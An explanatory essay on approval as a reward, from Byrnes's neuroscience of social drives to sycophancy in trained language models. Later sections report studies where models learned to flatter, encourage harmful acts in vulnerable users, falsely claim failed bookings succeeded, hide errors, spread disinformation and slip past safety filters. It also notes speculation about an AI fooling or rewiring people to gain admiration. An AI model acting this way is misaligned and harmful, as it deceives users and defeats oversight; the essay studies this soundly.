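With a discount factor γ of 0.9 per meeting, a good opinion is worth 3.6, so the agent would give up a thank-you today to keep it. With γ at 0.5, a good opinion is worth only 0.4, and the agent would take the thank-you. The same approval reward can therefore produce an agent that seeks immediate praise or one that protects its reputation. Protecting its reputation might mean admitting a mistake early or hiding it well, depending on how often the colleague discovers mistakes.

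### Byrnes's four social rewards

Byrnes thinks human social motives grow out of rewards much like this one. He sorts them by whether I regard the other person as a friend or an enemy, and by whether that person is thinking about me at the time:

| | They are not thinking about me | They are thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | *Sympathy Reward*: I want them happy and not suffering | *Approval Reward*: I want them to like and admire me |
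| Enemy | *Schadenfreude Reward*: I want them suffering and not happy | *Provocation Reward*: I want to pick fights with them |

Sympathy Reward resembles the rewards for others' welfare that researchers give to agents in social dilemmas. An important difference between Approval Reward and the shift agent's thank-yous is that a person can receive Approval Reward just by thinking. For example, if I realise that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment, I feel good now.

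Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain why brains might work this way. If only the sight of a spider triggered the bad signal, a person could stop the signal by closing their eyes. To avoid this, the brain has to generalise from seen spiders to suspected ones before it issues the signal. He argues that, in the same way, a brain that rewards the approval of someone present will also reward imagined approval.

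Norm-following could come from this imagined approval. If my friends admire honesty, I feel a little pride when I tell the truth, because part of me imagines them approving, even if they never find out. The approval that counts comes from people who seem likeable and important. Byrnes notes that 13-year-olds copy the norms of 17-year-olds but ignore those of 40-year-olds, or break them to show off.

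Status-seeking could come from the reward of approval. Friends can feel good about me in general as well as about a particular thing I did, so being liked and admired becomes rewarding too. Byrnes also traces less attractive habits to this reward, such as claiming credit, dodging blame and flattering people. Some writers think the underlying goal is prestige, so that I enjoy giving Zoe good news because she will think more of me later. Byrnes thinks I enjoy it because she is pleased with me now, and her higher opinion is a by-product. He concedes that the two theories predict nearly the same behaviour.

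Almost all of this is conjecture about the brain. Byrnes attributes the four rewards to a "compassion / spite circuit" in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but as far as he knows, nobody has yet found the groups of neurons it requires. His preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) draws on research into areas such as the amygdala, and he presents the result as a sketch. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he calls for maps of neural connections and other experimental data to ground what he describes as "armchair hypothesizing". The everyday observations about pride and status could be right even if the circuit doesn't exist.

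### What readers objected to

One reader of Byrnes's essay on approval accepted that the desire for approval could explain why people follow norms, but not that it could explain why they enforce them. Punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take it as a sign that the punisher values honesty. If nobody punished liars at first, nobody could have learned to make that connection.

Byrnes replied with a two-step explanation. Suppose Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will choose one. Beth's campaigning makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice starts to treat her as an enemy and gets angry. Her anger doesn't require approval as a reward, but it and similar cases teach everyone that people get angry at things they dislike. Carol, who admires Doris, can later get angry at a liar to show that she shares Doris's love of honesty. The reader found this plausible,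 provided that Byrnes could explain how someone goes from friend to enemy. Part of the objection still stands, because enforcement needs another drive to get started.

Another reader thought the concept explained too much. Byrnes had suggested that someone saving up for a car is motivated mostly by immediate pride in the plan, not by the distant car. The reader wrote that if approval can explain that, it can explain nearly anything, and that it isn't clear what the theory predicts that a rival theory wouldn't. This seems to me the most serious objection, because imagined approval is hard to observe.

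In a third exchange, a reader reported feeling almost no concern for others' suffering but caring intensely what people thought of them. This is a problem for a theory in which one circuit produces both sympathy and the wish for approval. Byrnes speculated, with many caveats, that the reader might feel concern without noticing it, or might have learned early on to shut out sympathy because it was too painful. Either could be true, but if strong sympathy can explain both the presence and the absence of sympathy, nobody can test the theory without independent measurements.

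### Whether approval would restrain a powerful AI

Other readers asked whether an AI with an approval reward would just learn to fool people. Byrnes shares this worry. He has said he has strong concerns about the idea but no proof that it can't work. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he examines the idea for "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical AI that is as capable as people and learns the way he thinks brains do. He doesn't expect today's language models to develop into such a system, so his doubts don't automatically apply to them.

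Byrnes presents part of the discussion as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that Byrnes pictures being caught and feeling ashamed when he is tempted to lie, but that a far more capable AI could think of lies with no chance of detection. If it wanted admiration, it might even alter people's brains so that they admired it more.

The optimist answers that fear of being caught doesn't explain how Byrnes behaves. Byrnes dislikes lying even to people who wouldn't mind, and he is happy to annoy people in public when he is confident that he's right. He is protecting his picture of himself as honest. Byrnes concludes that motives like this could survive an extreme imbalance of power but won't appear automatically.

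Producing them is difficult. An AI could acquire its values from people it admires, as someone might take up wine because their friends love it. Byrnes calls this the "person-first" path. He objects that every instance of approval involves someone expressing it, whether or not honesty is involved, so the AI would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, much like the agent in the twelve meetings.

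Byrnes prefers a "desire-first" path, in which someone starts out loving the taste of wine and later becomes proud of being a connoisseur. An AI that disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding might similarly come to be proud of finding out the truth and sharing it. Byrnes admits that he is unsure how this works in people, and the pessimist in his piece calls the idea a "convoluted Rube Goldberg plan".

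Even if an AI starts out with a good sense of right and wrong, it might not keep it. If developers keep updating that sense from people's reactions, the AI will eventually meet situations where those reactions no longer reflect what people care about. If developers stop the updates, the AI's understanding of the world will keep changing until the old lessons no longer mean what they did. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable but leans towards continuing the updates, mainly because that is what happens with people.

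A commenter on the *Notes* suggested instead an AI so averse to risk that it would take a small guaranteed payment over a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes asked how its owners would judge its work. If they graded its safety plans by how good they sounded, he wrote, they would get plans that sounded good. The commenter answered that people could let such an AI work on the problem by itself, without checking everything it produced. The proposal would then depend on trust in the AI's aversion to risk rather than on approval of its work.

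### Likes and the timing of posts

The evidence that approval works as a reward in people is stronger than the evidence for any particular brain circuit behind it. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, a philosophy paper, argues that approval and disapproval have reinforced and punished behaviour since early in human history, and so helped to pass on norms. Researchers can measure part of this on social media, which records both the behaviour and the approval.

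In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021), Lindström, Bellander and colleagues analysed over a million posts by more than 4,000 people on Instagram and three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They treated posting for likes as similar to a rat pressing a lever for food, and asked whether likes affected the time between posts.

Their model balances two costs. Posting again quickly takes effort, while waiting means missing out on likes. In a simple version with these properties, a gap of τ between posts costs

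C/τ + R̄τ

where C is the person's sensitivity to effort and R̄ is the average rate at which they have been collecting likes. The total cost is lowest when τ equals the square root of C/R̄, so someone whose likes quadruple should halve the gap between posts. A person who learns from likes keeps revising R̄, and the gap changes with it.

This learning model explained the timing of posts better than a model with a fixed posting rate for about 70% of Instagram users. When a user's estimated reward rate was high, the gaps between posts were about 18% shorter, a difference of roughly eight hours. On the forums, they were 8%, 16% and 18% shorter. A 1% rise in the reward rate was associated with a 0.34% fall in the gap on Instagram, somewhat less than the 0.5% that the simple formula predicts.

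People differed a great deal in how they responded to likes. One of the four groups that Lindström and colleagues identified hardly responded at all, and the fixed-rate model described that group better. Likes also seemed to matter less to people with more followers.

The records alone can't prove that likes cause posting, because a good holiday could produce both more photographs and more likes. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. They gave each post 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes. The effect is modest and the session was short, but the experiment shows that likes changed how often people posted.

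Timing is a narrow measure, though. The study doesn't track whether people began to post different things or hold different opinions, and a theory of norms needs evidence of such changes. Disapproval may also be less effective at correcting people than approval is at encouraging them. Lindström and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people whose posts got negative ratings went on to write worse ones.

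### The GPT-4o update

The effects of approval as a reward appeared on a much larger scale in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the April update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

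A weighted sum can start to favor a different reply without any large change in the weights. Suppose a frank reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user ratings, and a flattering one scores 6 and 9. These numbers are illustrative, as OpenAI has not published its real signals or weights. With a fifth of the weight on ratings, the frank reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. With two fifths, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8, so training now favors flattery even though the primary signal's scores have not changed.

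OpenAI calls this an early assessment. It says each change had looked beneficial by itself, and it suspects that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. It reports no experiment that removed only the ratings signal, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed to the flattery.

The tests before release missed the problem partly because one of them also relied on users' approval. OpenAI did not require a model to pass a test for flattery before launch. The model did well on the other automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that the model had just learned to maximise, so a good result was weak evidence that the model was better.

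The release finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It has since promised to test for flattery before each release, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics look good, and to give more weight to its testers' impressions.

### Learning which users to flatter

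We can't tell from OpenAI's account what approval does without the other signals. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on user ratings alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, they trained the model towards replies with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones, then collected new conversations.

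| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the idea | To encourage it |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about an error | To claim the booking had worked, or to put the user off the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something risky | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the risk |
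| A user asks a loaded political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters learned it too.

In these tests, harmful replies could win any simulated user's approval, which isn't realistic for the therapy chats. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some users gullible or dependent and had the rest reward sound advice. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions and give them harmful encouragement, while it advised everyone else properly.

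Suppose, as an invented example, that most users rate sound advice 8 and encouragement 1, while the vulnerable 2% rate them 2 and 10. Giving everyone sound advice earns an average rating of 7.88, and giving everyone encouragement earns 1.18. Giving each group the reply it prefers earns 8.04. This tailored policy harms every vulnerable user but raises the average by only 0.16 over sound advice for everyone, so a company watching the average would barely notice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity detected no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% vulnerable users.

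The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had told it. The stated goal is a poor guide to what training rewarded, as it was with the language agents that invented reasons for avoiding a colleague.

These experiments involved no real people, and Williams and colleagues call the set-up for risky advice unrealistic. The 2% result makes these weaknesses less serious, because the argument matters even if only a few real users rate replies as the simulated vulnerable users did.

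### Winning over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), approval comes from an audience that chooses between rival messages. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different backgrounds, who compared two messages and picked one. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of both messages.

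GPT-4o checked the results for several kinds of misconduct. With the second version of training, the share of messages it flagged changed as follows:

| Problem | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
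| Social media: encouraging harm | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Nine of the ten figures rose, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80.

The best-known figures from the paper make the effect look larger and more uniform than this. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is Qwen's change from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's disinformation in the same task fell by 29%, even though its posts also became more popular. For sales, the abstract pairs a 6.3% gain with a 14.0% rise in deception, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

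Many of the changes are also small in absolute terms. Each test covered 1,024 products, candidates or stories, so Qwen's misrepresentation rose from about 9 pitches to 13. Its sales hardly improved, with a win rate only half a percentage point above 50%. Qwen's increase on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance.

In the one comparison El and Zou ran with real people, participants saw pairs of sales pitches by Llama and chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56%). This suggests that what pleases a simulated audience also pleases people to some extent. Approval doesn't always reward lying, as Llama's social media posts show, but it does little to discourage it.

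### Attempts at a remedy

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed standard safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy chats. They did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was under control.

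The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove harmful ones before the model could learn from them, however highly the user had rated them. The researchers tried a general prompt, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every setting, and the benefits of the better ones didn't add up when they were combined.

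When the researchers filtered the booking conversations, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to steer users away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The filter had removed the lies it could detect, but other ways of hiding the error still earned higher ratings. In the therapy chats, the filter caught most of the openly harmful replies, but the model could still learn to be harmful from the borderline ones that got through.

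A filter of this kind acts as a minimum standard, and approval is the only goal beyond it. Neither Williams and colleagues nor El and Zou rewarded accuracy alongside approval, so their experiments can't show how well a learner with both goals would resist favoring approval over accuracy. GPT-4o had both goals, but the balance between them still failed.

Withholding information about the rater from the model might help more. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most of them share. A chatbot gets a lot of information about its users, which could let it exploit their individual weaknesses. Developers can't easily withhold this information if they want the chatbot to personalise its answers.

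OpenAI proposed a different change in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This would help when users eventually find out what happened. Someone who rated the booking agent after arriving at the airport would not reward a false confirmation. But someone the agent had talked out of the trip might never learn that the booking tool had failed, and could still be grateful for the advice a year later.
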